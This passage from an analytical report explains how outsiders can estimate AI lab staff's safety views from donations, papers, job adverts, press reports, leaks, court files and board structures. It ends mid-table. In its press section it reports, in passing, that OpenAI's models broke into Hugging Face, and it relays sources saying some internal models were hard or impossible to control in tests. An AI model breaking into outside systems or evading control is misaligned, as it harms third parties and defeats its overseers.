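Lab employees who never post about AI may still donate to a politician, write research papers or review their employer online. Labs also publish job adverts, which show which teams they want to expand. These records cover many people who would ignore a survey, and hardly anyone donates or writes a paper to influence an outsider's estimate of staff opinion. But none of the records directly measures willingness to give up speed or revenue for safety, and they can be a poor guide to it.

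### How donations become an index

US candidates and political committees must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes these records, so an outsider can search for donors who listed OpenAI as their employer.

Management researchers have long used these records to measure a company's politics. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, used employees' donations to place large American companies on a scale from liberal to conservative. Building an index of this kind takes five steps:

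1. Choose a period, ideally several elections long, so that one unusual race doesn't dominate.
2. Collect every donation from people who named the company as their employer, including misspellings and the names of its divisions.
3. Remove executives and directors if the index is meant to describe rank-and-file staff.
4. Sort the recipients into two sides, then work out one side's share of the donors, of the donations and of the money.
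5. Average these shares, or report them separately.

The share of donors is a better measure of staff opinion than the share of donations, the share of money or an average of all three, because it counts each person once. Suppose 36 employees of a lab make 90 donations worth $400,000 to supporters of AI regulation, and four make 10 donations worth $1.6 million to opponents. The supporters' side then has 90% of the donors, 90% of the donations and 20% of the money, which average 67%.

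The political scientist Adam Bonica built a database that places donors and candidates on one left–right scale, based on who gives to whom rather than on party labels. Candidates who share many donors end up close together. This can separate a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one, but a single scale can't isolate views on AI.

Some evidence suggests that employees' donations reflect real characteristics of their company. According to Penn State, Hambrick said that a donor's employer predicts which party they give to much better than their state does. Gupta and his co-authors found that a company's political leaning was related to its record on social responsibility, and that the relationship was stronger at companies that rely heavily on their staff, as AI labs do. Neither finding shows that employees who don't donate agree with those who do.

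The largest recent dataset doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic. OBHDP (2025), a newsletter about a management journal, describes scores based on 107 million donation records, with separate figures for employees, top managers, chief executives and boards. The scores cover 4,133 publicly traded companies from 1992 to 2022, and neither lab was publicly traded in that period. An outsider studying either lab has to use the FEC records directly.

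### What lab employees gave in 2025 and 2026

Two Democratic candidates for Congress in 2026 received much of the money that lab staff donated. Alex Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for frontier labs. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted donations in FEC records from January 2025 to June 2026. The committees in the last column all supported Bores or other candidates who favour AI regulation.

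| Employer | To Bores | To Wiener | Large gifts to committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 people, $254,000 | 34 people, $200,000 | Five people, $2.2 million to Public First; one person, $790,000 to Dream NYC |
| OpenAI | 16 people, $86,000 | 17 people, $93,000 | Two people, $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance; one person, $200,000 to Dream NYC |
| Google DeepMind | Not reported | Four people, $19,000 | One person, $250,000 to Public First |

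Fearn (2026), relaying a WIRED article, reports that seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 in total. The two counts are compatible if the other five gave around $10,000 between them.

If Anthropic hired steadily, it had about 4,700 employees at the end of June, so Bores's 45 donors there were about 1% of staff. His 16 donors at OpenAI were between 0.2% and 0.4% of staff, depending on the headcount used. The correction formula for open letters works here too, but it gives a very wide range when so few people take part. Suppose only safety-minded staff at Anthropic donated to Bores. If 10% of safety-minded staff donated, they make up about 10% of the company, but if 2% did, they make up 48%.

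Donors also differ from their colleagues. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that they were a subset of workers with strong political opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security. Many of OpenAI's largest donors appear to work on safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The newsletter also suggests that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they expect to do the most good, partly explains the scale of the donations. Posts on a forum popular with the movement's followers urged support for Bores and Wiener, so the donors may not have decided independently. Only US citizens and permanent residents can legally donate, which excludes researchers on work visas and many of DeepMind's London staff.

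Donating was a small sacrifice for many Anthropic employees. About half of them held shares worth more than $10 million when the company listed, and the most that one person could give a candidate was $7,000, or 0.07% of that. Bores and Wiener also favoured rules that would bind every large developer, so donating to them is closer to "stop together" than to "stop alone". It is a much weaker commitment than either, because the RAISE Act doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Donations from OpenAI employees are better evidence of personal views than those from Anthropic employees, because the OpenAI donors were opposing their president, Greg Brockman, while the Anthropic donors were supporting the same cause as their chief executive.

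Mission Local's account includes no large donations from rank-and-file staff to opponents of regulation, but many staff could still oppose regulation. Leading the Future, the main committee on that side, already had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, so an engineer with $3,500 to spare had little reason to donate it. As with public statements, commercially minded staff can get what they want without leaving a record.

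The employer listed for a donor can also cause errors. Transformer found that $17,500 of donations listed under OpenAI came from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That was nearly 6% of the money attributed to OpenAI staff at the time. Transformer's running tracker shows $274,451 in donations by Google employees, but it doesn't list Public First as a recipient, so it omits the $250,000 that Mission Local found a DeepMind engineer gave to Public First. This may be because the filing named DeepMind rather than Google. Including that donation would nearly double the total.

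### Keeping staff money separate

Companies and their founders have given far more than staff have, and combining their donations with those of staff can reverse the result. OpenAI employees gave about $584,000 to the candidates and committees in the table. Brockman gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, and his wife, Anna, gave the same. Nearly all of the OpenAI employee money favoured regulation if the index excludes Brockman, but only about 4% did if it counts him as an employee.

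Anthropic has the same problem in the other direction. Transformer's tracker shows $40 million from the company to Public First's nonprofit arm and $5.29 million from individuals who work there. Seven people's gifts to Public First and Dream NYC make up about three-quarters of the individual money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Excluding his $1 million, the other six people's gifts still make up 69% of the remaining individual money.

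In February 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told staff that they could support whomever they liked but that the company wouldn't match Anthropic's donations, according to Gold's (2026) *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* adds that it has no employee-funded committee. OpenAI has not stayed out entirely, though. Leading the Future's organisers consulted Lehane when they were setting it up, a spokesperson acknowledged in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

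Industry-wide donation totals don't help estimate views inside a lab. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, nearly all of which must have come from people and companies whose views are already known. Founders also change their minds for reasons unrelated to staff. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the Brockmans backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

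Donations to AnthroPAC, an employee-funded committee that Anthropic launched in April 2026, are harder to classify. The tracker lists 384, totaling $360,074, from account executives, recruiters and a tax manager as well as researchers. They cover a wider range of jobs than most evidence about labs. But AnthroPAC promotes the company's interests in Washington, and an employee might donate because she wants AI regulation or because she wants her shares to do well.

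### Why party is a poor guide

Most indices compare donations to Democrats with donations to Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI staff gave about $296,000 to Democratic candidates and groups and nothing to Republicans, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*. A party index would put OpenAI at the liberal extreme for that quarter. But $200,000 of that was the single gift to Dream NYC, which backed Bores in a Democratic primary. A gift to Micah Lasher, the Democrat who beat him, would have had the same effect on the index.

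The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, puts donations from Anthropic staff at about $1.6 million, which looks too low. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to Public First alone that quarter.

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation fund both parties. Leading the Future supports Democrats and Republicans, and Public First has an affiliated committee for each party. Anthropic staff gave $105,000 to the Republican committee, Defending Our Values, and an index based on party would count that money as a conservative donation. AnthroPAC's donations went 55% to Republicans and 45% to Democrats. A company that needs support from both parties would split its money similarly, whatever its staff thought about safety. Executives may have similar motives. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder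 Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes Tom Brown as both Amodei's "White House whisperer" and a new donor to Republican causes.

*VRscores* measures the politics of a workforce from voter registrations, so it doesn't rely on donors. But even with a more complete count of Democrats and Republicans at a lab, an outsider still couldn't tell how many of either would delay a launch for safety reasons.

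To measure views on AI, the outsider should replace the two parties with candidates and committees for and against AI regulation, and choose them before looking at who donated. Even then, some donors will have given for other reasons. For example, Wiener has represented San Francisco in the state senate for years, and a local engineer may have donated because they like his housing policies.

### Counting safety papers

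Research papers cover staff who never donate, including foreign staff. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to find preprints (papers posted before peer review) with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the category that fitted best.

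| Category | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 39% |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 24% |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Five smaller categories | 1% to 4% each |
| Reducing risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0% |

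The count is out of date because most of Anthropic's current staff joined after it ended. A fault in the code also left some relevant papers out of the first version, which had to be corrected.

A bigger problem with using safety papers to measure staff opinion is that the most common category also has the clearest commercial use. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a manager who cared only about revenue would have funded it. Delaney and colleagues studied how reputation, regulation and usefulness encourage companies to do each kind of research. They left employees' values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell how those values affect the choice of topic.

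The count of 80 papers also doesn't show what share of a lab's research is on safety. To estimate that, an outsider needs to count the lab's other papers too, and the result depends on what the lab lets people publish. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them on safety, then decides to keep 60 of the others secret because they would help competitors. The safety share of its published papers rises from 20% to 50%, although the same people are doing the same work. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research may also go unpublished, because it would help competitors or people trying to defeat a model's safeguards, or because researchers don't want the bother of writing a paper.

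Counting authors comes closer to counting staff than counting papers does. An outsider can list everyone at the lab who wrote a paper in a given year and work out how many wrote mainly about safety. This still measures what people work on, which their managers partly decide, rather than their views.

### Job adverts and team sizes

Job adverts are easier to count, and they reveal what a lab intends to spend money on. The outsider should save every advert on the lab's careers page on one day, remove duplicates for the same post in different cities, and divide the number of safety posts by the total. Nearly everything then depends on the definition of a safety post, as this invented lab with 400 openings illustrates:

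| Rule for counting a post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing AI catastrophes | 12 | 3% |
| The above, plus testing models and building safeguards | 40 | 10% |
| The above, plus fraud, child protection and cybersecurity | 80 | 20% |
| Any advert containing the word "safety" | 380 | 95% |

The last rule fails because companies tend to use the same description of themselves in every advert, and a lab's description is likely to mention safety. Even the third rule includes a lot of work that any large internet company has to do. A share can't be interpreted without its counting rule, so comparing two labs requires applying the same rule to both.

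A one-day count also exaggerates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. Suppose a lab opens 100 sales posts and 10 safety posts every 90 days, and fills a sales post in 30 days but a safety post in 120. On a typical day about 33 sales posts and 13 safety posts are open, so safety makes up 29% of open posts but only 9% of new ones. Counting only adverts that first appeared during the quarter avoids this. Departures can distort the count too, because a safety team that keeps losing people has to keep advertising.

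The size of the safety team is a better measure of what a lab has already done, but the same headcount can mean different things. Jacob Hilton, an insider at OpenAI, counted about 30 people in 2022, or about 10% of the organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, another insider, also counted about 30 for the period before the departures of 2024, but they made up about 4%. The two used different definitions. Counting became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI put safety and research under one executive.

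A large safety team doesn't necessarily have the resources it needs. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that much.

Team size is a particularly bad measure of the number of safety-minded staff. At the invented lab where 350 of 1,000 researchers would say yes to "stop alone", suppose the safety team has 60 members and 54 of them would say yes. The team then contains only 15% of the researchers an outsider is looking for, and the other 296 work elsewhere. Moving 60 people from other teams would double the safety team's size and change the lab's priorities without changing anyone's opinion.

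### Employer reviews

Staff can review their employer anonymously on sites such as Glassdoor, which should encourage honesty, but the people who write reviews may not be representative of all staff. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (2018), Ioana Marinescu and colleagues compared volunteered reviews with those people wrote in return for fuller access to Glassdoor. The two sets of ratings were distributed differently, consistent with people who hold strong opinions being more likely to volunteer.

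Glassdoor's data couldn't show what a full set of reviews would look like, so the researchers also ran an experiment with online workers. Some had to review their employer, and others could choose whether to. The voluntary reviews again differed from the compulsory ones, but the bias shrank when the researchers offered a fairly large payment or appealed to people's wish to help others.

Even an unbiased set of employee reviews would mostly measure satisfaction with pay, hours and managers. A two-star rating may come from an employee who thinks the lab rushes launches or from one who thinks the safety team delays them. The text is more useful than the rating, and an outsider could code it in the same way as public statements. But most reviewers won't mention safety, and a lab can ask satisfied staff to post reviews.

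### Management's priorities and staff opinion

| Record | Evidence about management's priorities | Evidence about staff opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Company's and founders' donations | Strong for the policies they want, though some gifts may be for access | Almost none |
| Employees' donations | Weak | Good for the individual donor, especially one who opposes an executive; poor for the other 99% |
| Donations to an employee-funded committee | Moderate, through the candidates it supports | Weak, because safety and share prices are both plausible motives |
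| Safety papers | Moderate, but mixed with rules on secrecy | Weak; authors' names help to build a staff list |
| Job adverts | Moderate for planned spending, if the counting rule is narrow | Almost none about current staff; a hint about future ones |
| Safety-team size | Good for past spending, if the team also has computing power | Weak, because most safety-minded staff may work elsewhere |
| Employer reviews | Weak | Weak for ratings; occasional useful detail in the text |

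## Press accounts, leaks and court documents

Many more people read headlines about frightened AI employees than look up donation records. The articles can contain facts no other source has, such as private messages between staff. But reporters choose whom to talk to and what to print for reasons that have little to do with measuring opinion.

### How employees become anonymous sources

Some employees contact a reporter themselves, usually because something at work has alarmed or angered them. Otherwise the reporter messages dozens of people or asks one source to suggest another. Asking for suggestions is as likely as any other referral chain to stay within one social circle. Executives and press officers also brief reporters on condition that they aren't named. Few of these routes lead reporters to salespeople who are content with their jobs.

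Newspapers check their anonymous sources. At the New York Times, at least one editor must know who the source is, and around 2010 the standards editor made occasional spot checks, according to iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy*. In 2016 the paper also began requiring a department head or deputy to approve anonymous quotations (Poynter, 2016). The guidelines in the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous sources a ‘vexing problem’ in Washington* (2011) require sources' claims to have a sound factual basis and forbid anonymous speculation. The San Francisco Chronicle treats anonymity as a last resort and tells reporters to seek a response from the person or institution concerned.

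Rules like these make it likely that the employees exist and were in a position to know what they describe, but they don't show whether the employees are typical.

The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* warns readers against automatically dismissing anonymous sources, because some have good reason to fear being named. Staff at OpenAI have such a reason, because in September 2026 its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them a week later. They were suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and not for speaking out, while the three deny sharing anything confidential. One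 of them, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

Fear of this kind can distort press reports in two directions. It keeps some worried employees quiet, so reporters find fewer of them. Those who talk anyway are probably the most alarmed, so their quotes make worried employees sound more extreme than they typically are.

Reporters also need a story, and a dispute makes a better one than a team that finishes its safety review and ships on time. Suppose five of a lab's 50 teams each have a serious dispute about safety. If reporters write about four of those disputes and none of the other 45 teams, all the coverage describes disputes, although 90% of the teams had no serious one.

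The amount of press coverage doesn't reflect how many people are involved or how senior they are. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, as a low-level employee of four months whose warning got 142 million views on X. Anthropic's chief executive had been giving Axios similar warnings for years. Fortune (2026) lists earlier events that drew less attention, including the departures of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton from Google and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI, and the July letter signed by more than 1,100 employees.

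### The reports of September and November 2026

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Isaac and Conger reported for the New York Times on the reaction at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google (*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). They relied on about a dozen employees, some other sources and messages the newspaper had seen. The longer copy in The Irish Times shows how many sources each claim had.

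| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many researchers used office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise and raise awareness of AI risk | A dozen employees across the companies |
| After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do | Nine of the people |
| Some workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards | Six of the people |
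| Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed | Two of the people |
| The companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| Some Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon | Messages from two employees in a group chat |

The most quotable claim is that many agreed AI was being built too rapidly. It comes straight after the claim from nine people, but the article gives no number for it. The "many" also seem to be people who had gathered to discuss the danger, and who were more likely than their colleagues to think this. The article is good evidence that worried employees were organising at several companies and that some were lobbying their bosses, but it gives no basis for estimating what share of staff they were.

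Some of the sources probably had a motive to talk, since the article is about people trying to raise awareness. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and publicity would help it do that.

Vanguardia's *Al interior de las conversaciones sobre el fin del mundo*, a Spanish translation, has the fullest set of company replies. Anthropic said it regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities and the world would benefit from a legal and verifiable way for the industry to control the pace of releases. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't adequately safeguard. Google DeepMind declined to comment. The translation also discloses that the Times has a conflict of interest, because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

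Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, made a stronger claim about numbers, writing that "many employees" no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She based this on more than two dozen "sources familiar with the internal debates", and the article refers to sources both inside and outside the two companies. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

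An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson also said that delays to the early training of a recent model had allowed more time for security. In the replies as printed, neither spokesperson addressed how many employees were worried.

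An employee who doubts that a model is safe to release isn't necessarily safety-minded. The sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. A commercially minded manager might also oppose releasing them, because an accident would be terrible for business. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to its own safety standards, so employees with doubts about that model were agreeing with management. The people who wanted all training to stop come closer to a yes on "stop alone" or "stop together", but Mills doesn't estimate how many there were.

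Four days later Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Her sources for this were three former employees and two "people familiar with the company", which has more than 5,000 staff. Former employees are well placed to describe how the culture changed while they were there, but possibly none of the five still worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

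### What two dozen sources establish

A reporter could find two dozen worried employees at OpenAI whether 2% or 60% of its staff were worried. The company has 4,500 employees, according to press reports, so 2% would be 90 people, and the reporter could still find two dozen sources if nearly three-quarters of them refused to talk. At 60%, there would be 2,700 worried employees. Axios covered two companies with about 9,800 staff between them, so 2% would be 196 people.

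A published article about worried staff would look much the same whether 2% or 60% of staff were worried. Suppose an outsider thinks such an article is 75% likely to appear if 2% are worried and 90% likely if 60% are. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2. If the outsider first thought the two shares equally likely, the article raises the probability that 60% are worried from 50% to about 55%.

The number of sources does rule out very small shares, because two dozen worried employees can't come from a lab that has only ten. Going further requires a guess about how many worried employees end up as sources. Suppose, generously, that Axios had 24 sources who all worked at the two labs and were all worried:

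| Worried employees who become sources | Worried employees | Share of 9,800 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 1,200 | 12% |
| 1 in 200 | 4,800 | 49% |

Nobody knows which row is right. It depends on both how willing staff are to talk to a reporter and how many people the reporter contacted. A reporter who stops at two dozen sources because the article is ready will get the same count whether 500 employees are worried or 5,000.

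A source who tells a reporter that many colleagues are worried is only giving an insider's estimate, and "many" may be a small share of the staff. Ninety people can seem like a lot, but they would be only 2% of OpenAI. Adding the Times's dozen sources to Axios's two dozen doesn't help much, because some people may have spoken to both.

### Reporting that would be more informative

A reporter could learn far more from fewer people by choosing them at random. Suppose a reporter picks one employee at random from each of ten departments, all ten answer honestly, and six are worried. If every department has the same share of worried staff, that result is about 46 times as likely when the share is 60% as when it is 20%. Even without random selection, worried sources in sales, legal and product would be better evidence of widespread concern than the same number on a safety team, where worry is expected.

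Some employees would refuse to answer, so the reporter should count refusals. Suppose a reporter contacts 60 randomly chosen employees, of whom 24 are worried, six aren't and 30 decline to answer. Between 40% and 90% of the 60 are worried, depending on the views of those who declined. If the reporter had to contact 600 people to get the same 30 answers, the range would be 4% to 99%. The article could contain the same quotations in both cases, so an outsider who wants to use it should ask the reporter how many people declined.

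Documents addressed to all staff can also help show how widely a concern is shared. If a chief executive writes to everyone to answer fears about a model, those fears have probably spread beyond one team, because an executive would be unlikely to publicize a complaint that few people had heard. Questions that staff submit before a company meeting are even better evidence if colleagues can vote for the ones they want answered.

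An internal ballot would be the best evidence. If 2,700 of a lab's 4,500 employees voted in secret on "stop together" and 1,620 said yes, then between 36% and 76% of all staff would say yes, provided they voted honestly. No such ballot seems to have leaked from a frontier lab.

### Tracing reprints to one original

A search for either story makes the reporting look more extensive than it is. The Times article appeared in Ireland, Singapore, India and Mexico under four different headlines. The copies carry the Times's name or its reporters' names and open with the same two messages from Anthropic staff.

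Editors cut these copies in different places. The Irish Times version lacks the note about the lawsuit and the companies' replies. The shortened one by Isaac and Conger refers to "six of the people" but omits the earlier mention of a dozen employees, so readers can't tell how many people the six were part of. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* describes the Anthropic messages as coming from a "company chat", while other versions use "group chat among workers". Hundreds of staff might read a company channel, but a private group may include only friends who already agree. Unless the Times clarifies which it was, it is safer to assume a private group.

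The Axios article spread mostly through rewrites, which can change its meaning. Omni's Swedish article *Källor på Anthropic och Open AI* attributes the claim to about twenty employees, but Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of whom worked elsewhere. Inc. Russia keeps the number of sources but omits "many" from its opening statement that employees doubt the models are safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* share so many phrases that both are probably based on the same news agency text. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds background but no new interviews with staff.

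An outsider can find the original by searching for a distinctive quotation or number, following phrases such as "told Axios" to the outlet they name, and opening the earliest version. Saving a dated copy helps because the original can change. The wording of Mills's article changed within hours. The outsider should then check each later article for new interviews or documents and give it no weight if it has none.

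A rewrite of another outlet's story occasionally contains something new. IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* adds that AI commentator Andrew Curran had noticed attitudes shifting since June among people he knew at the labs. That is one man's impression, but it is separate from Axios's reporting and can be counted as additional, weak evidence.

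Counting copies as separate reports can badly distort an estimate. With the likelihood ratio of 1.2 from above, the Axios article moves a 50% belief to 55%. Someone who also counted its six rewrites would apply that ratio seven times, for a combined ratio of about 3.6, and end up at 78%.

### Leaked messages

People write more freely when they don't expect outsiders to read their messages, although they may still want to impress colleagues or a boss. The main weakness of leaked messages is that someone selected them. If 4,500 employees each send 40 messages a day, they send 180,000 in total. A leaker who found one in every 100,000 alarming would have nearly two to pass on each day. Managers leak too, and may give a reporter a reassuring memo before a difficult announcement.

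An outsider should record who wrote each message, who could read it and how they responded. In a chat, one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying." "All" most naturally means the members of that chat, and the Times article doesn't give their number.

The Wall Street Journal's report on the dismissed researchers shows how small the audience for an internal message can be. In the summer of 2026, one of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, shared a link to a proposal that companies avoid making models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. The link was posted in a channel on OpenAI's internal messaging system with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If, hypothetically, 18 of the 24 had approved, they would have made up 75% of the channel but 0.4% of OpenAI's staff.

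Reactions are more useful in a channel that everyone can see. If 450 of 4,500 employees put a thumbs-up on a post calling for a pause, the post works like an open letter with a 10% signing rate, and the same correction formula applies. Managers can usually see who reacted.

### Evidence from *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking its founding agreement by putting profits ahead of safety. The case went to trial in late April 2026, and on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury didn't decide whether he was right about OpenAI's priorities, so the verdict is no evidence about them. The emails, private notes and sworn testimony that the case made public are more useful.

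In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, and lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial in *depositions*. The lawyers then choose which passages to show the court. Musk's side quoted Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI accused Musk of taking the journal out of context and published longer extracts. OpenAI had also published its own selection of early emails in 2024, in which Musk wrote that the project needed billions of dollars a year.

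Court documents are more trustworthy than an ordinary leak because an opponent who has the same files can correct a misleading quotation. But neither side in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had reason to look for a fair sample of opinion at the company. The legal questions narrowed the evidence further. When one of Musk's lawyers asked what an expert on AI could discuss, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

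Many of the central documents date from 2015 to 2018, when the founders were arguing over money and control. OpenAI had fewer than 100 employees in 2017. Even if they all still worked there, they would make up about 2% of a staff of 4,500, and their views may have changed since ChatGPT made the company rich. These documents can help explain why OpenAI has a commercial arm, but they don't show what an engineer hired in 2025 thinks of it.

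Lawyers also focus on the files of the people at the centre of a dispute, who in this case were mostly founders, executives, directors and investors. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo about Altman that he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. He said that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo is detailed evidence of how two senior executives saw Altman.

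Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer Altman's dismissal, or to feel strongly about it either way. Within days, nearly all of them had signed the letter threatening to leave, so even a co-founder who worked with them every day had badly misjudged their reaction. An executive's remark about staff mood therefore deserves no extra weight just because it appears in a court exhibit.

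Twelve former OpenAI employees also asked the court to hear them in April 2025. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one accused Altman of lying to employees about his role in the agreements that kept departing staff from criticising the company. The twelve had volunteered to support one side of a lawsuit, and someone could share their complaints about honesty and ownership but still want OpenAI to build faster.

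An outsider searching court files should look for documents about employees as a group, such as a staff survey, the questions submitted before a company meeting or a list of objections to a launch. A lawyer who files a survey of 700 employees probably chose it because it helps a client. But if the exhibit includes the question, the number of people invited and all the answers, an outsider can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of those invited who hold a given view. Executives' emails don't allow that calculation, however many are filed.

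## What the board's composition says about the staff

Court files mostly show what founders, executives and directors thought. A lab's directors are also publicly named, and there are few enough to research in an afternoon. But staff at the main labs don't choose the board, so we can't assume that half the staff worry about catastrophe just because half the directors do.

### Who chooses the directors

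A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept about 26% of the company's shares and the power to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, and most of them also sit on the company's board. Sam Altman has a seat as chief executive, but the rest of the staff have no vote on who the directors are.

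The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety or security questions must consider the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.

At Anthropic, a trust and the founders share control of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to protect the company's public purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. It kept its powers when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and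 Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three outright and nominates a fourth, who can't gain or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, so the trust's majority depends partly on the people it is supposed to oversee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that one founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, is to sit on the committee.

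The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special voting power, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote it. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that if they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The founders start to lose the share after 90 days with fewer than three of them eligible, although Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before they lose it. The trust would keep its own rights after that.

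NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The trust can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him.

Anthropic's staff have more formal say than staff at the other labs, but they can't choose a director either. Most own shares, and ordinary shares carry votes, but the founders' 50.1% decides any election in which those votes count, unless the founders are deadlocked. Class E shares give non-founder employees votes on a few matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

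Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so the relevant board is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Shareholders elect it every year, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes.

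In November 2018 about 20,000 Google staff walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and the organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board. Google changed its arbitration rules but didn't create the board seat.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board and staff came into open conflict. Three directors had left the board earlier that year, leaving six members, so four votes were enough to remove anyone.

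| Director | Other role | Voted to remove Altman | On the new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
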